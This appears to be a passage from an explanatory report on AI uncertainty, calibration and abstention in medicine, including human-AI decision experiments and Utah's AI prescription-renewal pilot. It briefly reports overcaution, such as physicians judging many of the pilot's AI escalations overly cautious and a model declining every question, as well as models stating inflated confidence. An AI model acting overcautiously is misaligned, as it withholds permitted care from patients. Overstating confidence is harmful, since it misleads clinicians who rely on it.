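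Companies have since released stronger models that are better at declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero on an earlier version in November 2025. However, Fable 5.2's figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. A model can achieve a low rate without much knowledge by declining often, and a very small model had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

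Stated confidence remains unreliable, though some models do better than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models judged whether texts contained made-up claims, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 and 18 percentage points. Among the other models in that study, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model explained 15%. Good calibration on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

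Even poorly calibrated confidence estimates can sometimes help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling each of a set of open mathematical conjectures. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it attempted but didn't settle, the settled one had received the higher estimate about 71% of the time. But in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to guess which text a teenager had written, and for five of them, stated confidence didn't usefully indicate whether the guess was correct.

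None of these late-2026 tests removes the correct option from a medical image question, so it is unclear how far Fazla and colleagues' result applies to the latest models. Models differ widely when the image is removed. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Gemma-4-26B without the X-ray declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64% of its original correct answers. A missing image is easier to notice than a missing option. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis for 88% of 200 photographs in which only the skin lesion was covered. Asking it to describe the image first raised its abstention rate from 12% to 72%, so changing a hospital's prompt could change how often the system abstains.

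An update to the model can have the same effect, and the change is not always safer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A hospital that set its staffing or escalation threshold using the older version would need to repeat its tests before switching.

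## Experiments with people who are shown uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate helps people only if they make better decisions with it than without it. Studies often fail to distinguish four outcomes. Trust is how much people say they believe the AI, and agreement is how often their final answer matches its answer. Checking means looking at other evidence, such as the original image or a website. Accuracy is how often the final answer is right. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which higher agreement with an AI went along with lower stated trust and more testing.

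Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured agreement with right advice separately from recovery, which means rejecting wrong advice and finding the right answer. Together these determine accuracy:

accuracy = share of advice that is right × agreement with right advice + share that is wrong × recovery from wrong advice.

Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor accepts 95% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. The doctor gets 76 + 4 = 80 cases right. If an uncertainty display makes the doctor more sceptical, who now accepts 90% of the right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, the total falls to 72 + 6 = 78. The doctor corrects two more of the machine's errors but rejects four more of its right answers.

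### Automation bias among trained physicians

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The opposite is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than they do.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), a trial published in *NEJM AI*, tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

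Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered the share of correct diagnoses on the other three by about 29 percentage points. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to bad advice, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

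*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. This time all 72 doctors, who again had AI training, could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

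This is randomised evidence that a warning display can help clinicians, but the rating was an average from three language models of different families, not a measure of ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Such a rating can expose an error that ChatGPT makes confidently. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because errors that researchers insert are probably easier for other models to spot than mistakes they would all make. The doctors also saw both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

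### Warnings on the wrong answers

A display can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions if its warnings appear on the wrong cases. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed this with a puzzle in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 chose one from a set the person could not see. In the experiment, 210 people read records of these exchanges and said whether they would accept each move.

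| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

For the third row, the researchers used the answer key to add expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves. For the last row, they added the same expressions whenever the AI's stated beliefs about the possible pieces were spread widely enough. On the moves in this experiment, those beliefs were little or no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones.

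The AI chose the right piece only 36% of the time. Over 100 such moves, the acceptance rates imply that people would make about 56 correct decisions with only a description of what the AI had done, 67 with the well-placed hedges and 54 with the AI's own hedges. People paid attention to the hedges in both cases, but the AI's own hedges led them to reject many right moves, so they did slightly worse than with the description alone.

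### Marking words, claims or whole answers

A language model's answer can contain many claims, some more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about where the doubt lies helps people. They recruited 192 people in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web.

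The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the points for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
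|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Claims | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, an odds ratio of 1.62. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Confidence in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only trust would have missed the change in agreement.

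The diagram of claims had no significant effect on agreement but reduced checking. The rate of following links fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and the rate of web searches from 0.34 to 0.25 (odds ratios of 0.42 and 0.81). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. People still searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

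The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence, and each display had its own graphics. The researchers also left the scores uncalibrated, to match what people see in current systems. Calibrated scores might have improved decisions, although the questions were so hard that some participants who checked carefully still got half of them wrong.

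### Trust after seeing the map

Higher trust is a benefit only when the software is reliable enough to justify it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied software that outlines infected tissue on MRI scans and uses Monte Carlo dropout to produce a coloured map of uncertain areas. Nine physicians each assessed 30 outlines, 15 with the map and 15 without. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher with the map, at 3.7 instead of 3.4, although the map does not change the outline.

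Duan and colleagues report trust overall and by seniority. It rose by 0.9 points among residents and 0.4 among the most senior doctors. They chose ten good, ten middling and ten poor outlines, including five obvious failures, but do not report trust by outline quality, so the study does not establish that trust rose only where the software was right.

The overall rise of 0.6 points in trust is compatible with very different effects. Trust could have fallen by a full point on the five failures and risen by 0.92 on the other 25 outlines, which would be close to what a hospital wants. It could also have risen by 0.6 on all 30, in which case the map made doctors trust the failures more. Similarly, the faster reviews are a benefit if doctors saved time on good outlines, but not if they spent less time checking the failures. The map highlighted the faulty area in four of the five failures, but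 the study did not measure whether the doctors found the errors.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured pharmacists' accuracy separately for when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images of the prescribed pills, each making 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. For half of the pharmacists, the AI's advice came with a histogram of 50 predictions from Monte Carlo dropout. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

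| AI's advice | Checks per pharmacist | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a right drug | 60 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Reject a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Reject a right drug | 16 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| Approve a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| **All checks** | **100** | **91.3** | **94.2** | **93.1** |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to approve a wrong drug. But each group of 15 pharmacists made only 30 decisions after such advice, and the group with the histogram got 25 right, only two more than the group without it. Pharmacists who saw the histogram also reported more trust, but they were slightly less accurate over all checks than those who saw the advice alone, because they rejected more bottles that the AI had correctly approved.

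Needless rejections would matter more in a real pharmacy, where most bottles hold the right drug and most of the AI's advice is correct. The researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, and about 1.5% contain a dispensing error. If the rates in the table held there, the histogram would cause about 60 extra needless rejections a week and catch about one more wrong drug. A pharmacy might accept this, since a second look does less harm than the wrong medicine, but it would need staff to do the extra checks.

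The trial's evidence on effort is mixed. Lester and colleagues report that pharmacists decided faster with the histogram, except when the AI rejected a correct drug. But *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses eye-tracking data from the same experiment, reports that the histogram made pharmacists look at the original images for longer. They may have been doing useful checking, or they may have needed more effort to understand the display.

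### Formats that people can read

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested forecasts of staffing needs with 16 nurses and shift planners at a hospital. A dark line showed the forecast, and a lighter band around it showed the 95% prediction interval. A note behind an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

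The researchers asked participants to name particular days and scored their answers from 0 to 1, lowering the score for both missed and wrongly named days. Participants scored at least 0.94 when naming the days that needed action. With the band, they scored only 0.38 when naming the days when care demand was least uncertain and 0.31 when naming those when staff absences were most uncertain. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.0 out of 7 without the band and 3.9 with it, but confidence was not significantly related to how well they did. Lower confidence therefore doesn't prove that people have understood the uncertainty.

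A third version added a chart of past forecasts and what actually happened. Participants then found 75% of the days with the most uncertain absences, up from 44%, but did no better on the question about care demand. They always saw this version last, so practice may explain the gain.

A display can give uncertainty as a frequency instead of a band or percentage, for example by stating that the model is wrong in three of ten cases like this one. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people adjust their reliance on the model more appropriately. They also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The quality of the decisions people made with the model varied with their age and familiarity with statistics. A frequency sounds like a record of past cases, so a developer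 should state one only after checking it on patients like those the model will be used for.

Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Listing the alternatives to express doubt in a diagnosis can backfire. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases with an image and a short description. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

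Cohen and colleagues found that the best format for an AI's advice depends on the task. In two of their experiments, the AI was right on six of every ten questions. On visual puzzles, people who saw a probability for every option were right 60.5% of the time, the highest of any group but not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, people were right 47.0% of the time when they saw the probabilities, 48.5% when they saw only the answer and 72.5% when they saw a written explanation from the AI. People who saw probabilities on the logic questions would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI, because they rejected 45% of its right answers and corrected only 35% of its wrong ones.

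### When the reader can do better than the machine

Even a well-understood uncertainty estimate won't improve a decision unless the person using it is good at the cases the machine marks as uncertain. Suppose a machine reads 1,000 scans. It marks 800 as confident and gets 90% of them right, and it marks 200 as uncertain and gets 60% of those right. The hospital sends the uncertain scans to a doctor, whose answer replaces the machine's.

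| Who decides the uncertain scans | Confident scans right | Uncertain scans right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| Doctor who is right on 75% of them | 720 | 150 | 870 |
| Doctor who is right on 50% of them | 720 | 100 | 820 |

The uncertainty estimate is equally good in every row, and it correctly identifies the harder scans. Yet referral leads to 30 more correct answers with one doctor and 20 fewer with the other. Referral helps only if the doctor is right on more than 60% of the uncertain scans.

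A hospital that looks only at a doctor's overall accuracy could easily miss this. If the second doctor is right on 90% of the other 800 scans, the doctor's overall accuracy is 82%. That looks much better than the machine's 60% on uncertain scans, but the doctor is right on only half of the uncertain scans.

The doctor might also see the machine's answer and decide whether to keep it. The result depends on complementarity, the extent to which each is right where the other is wrong. The machine gets 80 of the 200 uncertain scans wrong. If the doctor's 100 right answers include 60 of those 80 scans, the pair could get 180 right, but only if the doctor always knew which answer to believe. If the machine also gets all 100 of those scans right, the pair can get no more than 120 right, which the machine achieves alone.

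Cases that are hard for people are often hard for AI too. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which showing people the AI's confidence scores made them follow its advice more often when confidence was high than when it was low. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes a similar overlap in examinations for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When wrong advice misled the examiners, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable.

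Doctors are more likely to do better on such cases when they have information the machine lacks, like the gynaecologist in the ovarian tumour example.

Keeping people from overruling confident advice can also help. Cohen and colleagues recalculated their results for the visual puzzles under a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. Agreement with the AI's right answers rose from 75.8% to 95.0%, while recovery from its wrong ones fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and did not test it on new participants. The rule would also let confident errors through without review, like those of the models that kept choosing a wrong option when the right one was hidden.

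### What training and interface tests should measure

A test of an interface needs at least three conditions: people without AI, people who see only the AI's answer, and people who see both the answer and the uncertainty display. Developers need the second condition to separate the effect of the display from that of the advice, and the first to tell whether wrong advice left people worse off than having no AI. Asking clinicians which display they prefer can't replace this comparison.

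For each condition, researchers should report how often participants agree with right advice and how often they recover from wrong advice. They should also report trust and review time separately for right and wrong advice. They should measure checking from logs of what participants opened or looked at, since participants may not remember or report it accurately. A few comprehension questions, such as which of two forecasts is less certain, would show whether participants understand the display before anyone interprets their decisions.

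An experiment must include enough wrong advice to measure its effect. The pharmacist trial had 30 decisions on wrongly approved drugs in each group. It would have needed about 570 independent ones per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 76.7% and 83.3%. It would have needed more if each person made several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

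Such a test will contain far more errors than normal work. In the experiments described here, between 21% and 64% of the AI's answers were wrong, which may keep people alert. A pharmacist who sees hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may stop looking closely. A hospital or pharmacy should therefore also add occasional test cases with known errors to routine work, with safeguards to ensure that these cases never reach a patient, and count how many errors the staff catch.

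The deployer also needs to know how accurate each group of readers is on the cases that the machine marks as uncertain. In the example with 1,000 scans, the deployer would use that figure to decide whether to refer cases to the doctor at all. If it is too low, the deployer could send those cases to a specialist or order another test.

Training can use the same cases. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the model's stated confidence. Staff may therefore learn more from practising on local cases and seeing the outcomes than from a lecture on what the score means. The practice cases should include confident errors as well as uncertain ones, because staff who see errors only alongside warnings may learn to assume that an answer without a warning is right.

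## Autonomous prescribing: who sets the threshold and who answers for errors

An autonomous prescribing system sends only some cases to a clinician, so its escalation threshold determines which patients a human considers at all. In the experiments on uncertainty displays, by contrast, people saw every case. Utah is testing an autonomous system for prescription renewals. Where to set the threshold is partly a question of values, because the people who pay for reviews are often not the people harmed by errors. One proposal would divide the blame for errors by type of uncertainty, but with current estimates, clinicians could be held responsible for a model's mistakes.

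### Utah's renewal pilot

The health company Doctronic signed an agreement with Utah in October 2025 and launched its service there in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules so that an AI system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

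The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the old label or bottle. The fee was $4 at launch, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The software checks the prescription against pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It must escalate the case to a physician if the information conflicts, if the patient may have a complication, or if the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The contract does not quantify these thresholds or mention calibration.

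The contract has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review them afterwards. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The first phase was due to end after 250 patients, but the office later required 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true rate of serious errors of up to about 1.2%.

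The state has published results from the first five months. The table converts the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* into cases per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overly cautious) |

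When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that its questions had not covered. The state has since begun an independent review.

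Uncertainty estimates are also less useful when information is missing. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office acknowledges that pharmacy records may leave out laboratory results, blood pressure readings and a doctor's decision to stop a drug, and that these gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The AI could be confident about a renewal only because it never received a kidney test result that would have raised doubt. The office still recommended encouraging, rather than requiring, patients to share their full records, partly because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

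In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) explained that a physician was still reviewing every decision. About three months after the launch, the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits.

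The pilot was still in its first phase in August. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and late that month the office said it still had to decide whether to continue the pilot.

### First prescriptions and a federal bill

Utah has approved a system that starts treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved treatments and does not treat severe acne.

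A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal program.

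The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would settle part of the question by letting an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. It had no cosponsors, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* listed it as still in a House committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

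### When the estimate decides who looks

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 prescription renewals, 20 of which are wrong, and physicians catch 80% of the wrong renewals they check. If they check every renewal, four wrong ones reach patients, no matter how good the AI's uncertainty estimates are.

Now suppose physicians see only the cases the AI marks as uncertain. If these include 15 of the 20 wrong renewals, physicians miss three of those 15 and never see the other five, so eight reach patients. If the AI marks only five of the 20, physicians miss one and never see the other 15, so 16 reach patients. The number of errors that reach patients doubles because the uncertainty estimate is worse, even though the AI's recommendations and the physicians' skill are the same in both cases.

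LaRocco, Tan and colleagues therefore argue in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) that an autonomous prescriber needs calibrated confidence and must abstain when its confidence is low. They also want it to tell the clinician which kind of uncertainty led to the escalation and to record its reasoning for each decision. They accept that such a system would resemble closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous agent, and consider this the right result.

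One objection is that narrow limits on what a system may do could keep patients safe without a reliable estimate of uncertainty. Utah relies heavily on such limits. For example, for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and send the case to a physician if any answer is yes. This rule works even if the AI is confidently wrong about the patient, as long as the patient answers correctly. But fixed rules cover only dangers that someone has foreseen.

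### What a threshold costs, and whom

A review is worth its cost when

chance that the renewal is wrong × chance that the reviewer catches it × harm from a wrong renewal > cost of the review.

Suppose that a physician's review costs $40, close to the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit, that it catches 80% of wrong renewals, and that the average harm from a wrong renewal is equivalent to $5,000. Review then breaks even when a renewal has a 40 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 1% chance of being wrong, so physicians should review any renewal with a higher chance.

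In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, the AI accurately estimates the risk at 0.2% for 7,500, 2% for 1,500, 5% for 800 and 20% for 200. Without review, 125 wrong renewals would reach patients.

| Requests that physicians review | Reviews | Wrong renewals that reach patients | Cost of reviews | Harm to patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 20% | 200 | 93 | $8,000 | $465,000 | $473,000 |
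| Risk of 5% or more | 1,000 | 61 | $40,000 | $305,000 | $345,000 |
| Risk of 2% or more | 2,500 | 37 | $100,000 | $185,000 | $285,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 25 | $400,000 | $125,000 | $525,000 |

The total is lowest when physicians review the 2,500 requests with a risk of 2% or more. If they reviewed only 1,000, whoever pays for the reviews would save $60,000, but 24 more patients would receive a wrong renewal, costing them $120,000.

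A company that pays for reviews but only for part of the harm would prefer fewer reviews. If it compensates patients for only a quarter of the harm, because most never make a claim, its own break-even risk is 4%, and it would choose 1,000 reviews. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 per claim or six months of fees, whichever was greater. With a liability of $200 per error, the break-even risk would be 25%, and a company that considered only its own costs would review none of the 10,000 requests. In May, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. It now says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to carry insurance or self-insure.

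The office also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Whether that holds depends on who pays for the review. A company that charges $4 for a renewal and pays a physician to check it would lose money on most escalations, while one that sells the patient a $39 visit might profit from them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some escalations too cautious. If tuning only raises the threshold, the system will also approve some renewals that did need a physician's review.

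Too many reviews can also harm patients. Someone who waits a week for a physician may run out of medicine, and the office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed. If the delay does an average of $100 of harm per review, the break-even risk in the example rises from 1% to 3.5%, and the 1,500 patients with a 2% risk are better off without a review. A patient with no regular doctor may therefore want a higher threshold than one who can see a doctor the next day.

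The right threshold also depends on the drug. If a wrong renewal of a blood thinner does harm equivalent to $100,000, the break-even risk is 0.05%, and physicians should review every request in the table. The pilot's 250 renewals per group of medicines were too few to show that errors are this rare. No statistical method can put a dollar value on a serious bleed, so whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment, even if they only choose a confidence level.

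All these calculations assume calibrated risks. If the AI understated every risk by a factor of three, patients with a 2% risk would appear to have a 0.67% risk. With a 1% threshold, nobody would review their renewals, and 24 more wrong renewals would be issued without anyone having decided to accept those errors.

### Whom clinicians would trust with the threshold

In June 2026, LaRocco and colleagues reported a survey of 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the others nurse practitioners. Few supported AI prescribing without a clinician's approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. For new prescriptions and refills of high-risk drugs, it was 5% or less.

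In the survey, 67.4% of respondents answered that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without calibrated escalation. Some of them probably oppose AI prescribing in any form, since the question had no option for that view, so the result does not show that all of them would permit it with escalation. The survey defined the mechanism as one that halts and sends a case to a clinician when confidence falls below a threshold, but did not explain what "calibrated" means.

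In a separate question, clinicians compared the safety of calibrated and uncalibrated escalation with that of no escalation. On a scale where 3 means "about the same" safety, the calibrated system scored 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. Clinicians therefore rated uncalibrated escalation as less safe than none. They could be right if people relied on the system and stopped checking for themselves.

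Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies with several kinds of members were the choice of 59.5% combined, but none of the three had a majority. In Utah, a company can propose safety benchmarks, which the office and the licensing agency must approve. The published benchmarks include measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, so a company could meet them with many escalation thresholds.

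The survey then described two cases that an AI had escalated because of low confidence. In the first, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one, which the researchers classed as aleatoric uncertainty. In the second, the training data contained few patients like the one being treated, which they classed as epistemic. About 60% of clinicians said the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches.

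| What the system should show | Several defensible drugs | Patient rare in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues count the second row as abstention and favour it for epistemic uncertainty, because a recommendation based on little evidence could still sway the clinician through automation bias. The shift in clinicians' preferences was large, but even for the rare patient fewer than half wanted the AI to withhold its recommendation. A system that always did so would go against many users' wishes.

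The first case is also a questionable example of aleatoric uncertainty. If nobody has compared two drugs properly, a clinical trial could show which is better, so the doubt comes from missing knowledge. That doubt is irreducible only for a clinician who has to decide today.

### Four prescriptions that went wrong

LaRocco and colleagues described four cases in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. Clinicians rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

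| AI's confidence | Did the AI communicate its confidence and escalate? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Organisations rated well above individuals |
| High | No | AI company rated 0.29 points higher than when confidence was low |
| Low | Yes, and the clinician agreed | Smallest gap between organisations and individuals |
| High | Yes, and the clinician agreed | Clinician rated 0.16 points lower than when confidence was low |

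The average rating for the three organisations was significantly higher than the average for the two individuals in all four cases. But the individuals' average combines the clinician with the patient, who always received the lowest rating. The clinician could therefore have rated higher than the AI company in the escalated cases without reversing the result. The researchers tested the regulator and the health system only as part of the organisations' average, so their analysis does not show how responsibility moved between those two.

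LaRocco and colleagues infer that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI discloses its uncertainty and they can make a real decision. However, the escalated cases differed from the others in three ways: the AI communicated its confidence, a clinician reviewed the case, and the clinician agreed with the prescription. Agreement alone could explain the shift in responsibility. The differences of 0.29 and 0.16 points are also small and come from exploratory comparisons.

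Most respondents worked for one university-associated hospital system, and clinicians with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey measured opinions about imagined cases, not what clinicians do when an AI escalates a real one. Clinicians also have a stake in who takes the blame. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

### Dividing the blame by type of uncertainty

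LaRocco and colleagues propose that responsibility for a bad outcome should depend on the kind of uncertainty involved. If the uncertainty was aleatoric, responsibility rests more naturally with the clinician who made the final decision. If the uncertainty was epistemic, responsibility rests more plausibly with the developer, who failed to establish the limits of the system's competence. They argue that a rule that treats all uncertainty alike cannot give the parties the right incentives.

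As in the regression problem, common methods report a model's own error as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble predicts the blood potassium of a patient with weak kidneys who stays on lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The true average for patients like her is 5.4 units, with a variance of 0.04, but every network predicts 4.8. If the networks made the same error in training, the ensemble will report an aleatoric variance of 0.04 + 0.6² = 0.40 and an epistemic variance of zero.

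Model error makes up 90% of the reported aleatoric variance. Yet the system would escalate the case as a close call, the physician might reasonably continue the drug, and the proposed rule would hold the physician responsible for the harm. The rule would also reward the developer for using a method that produces low epistemic estimates. The developer chooses the method and its settings, so it could influence the evidence that decides its own liability.

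The system can also make an error when its estimates of both kinds of uncertainty are low. It then renews the prescription without escalating, and the rule does not determine who is responsible. The survey answers point towards the developer, since clinicians rated the AI company as more responsible when the AI had been confidently wrong.

A clinician is not culpable for truly aleatoric uncertainty. If two drugs were equally defensible and the patient reacted badly to the one prescribed, the clinician may have made no mistake.

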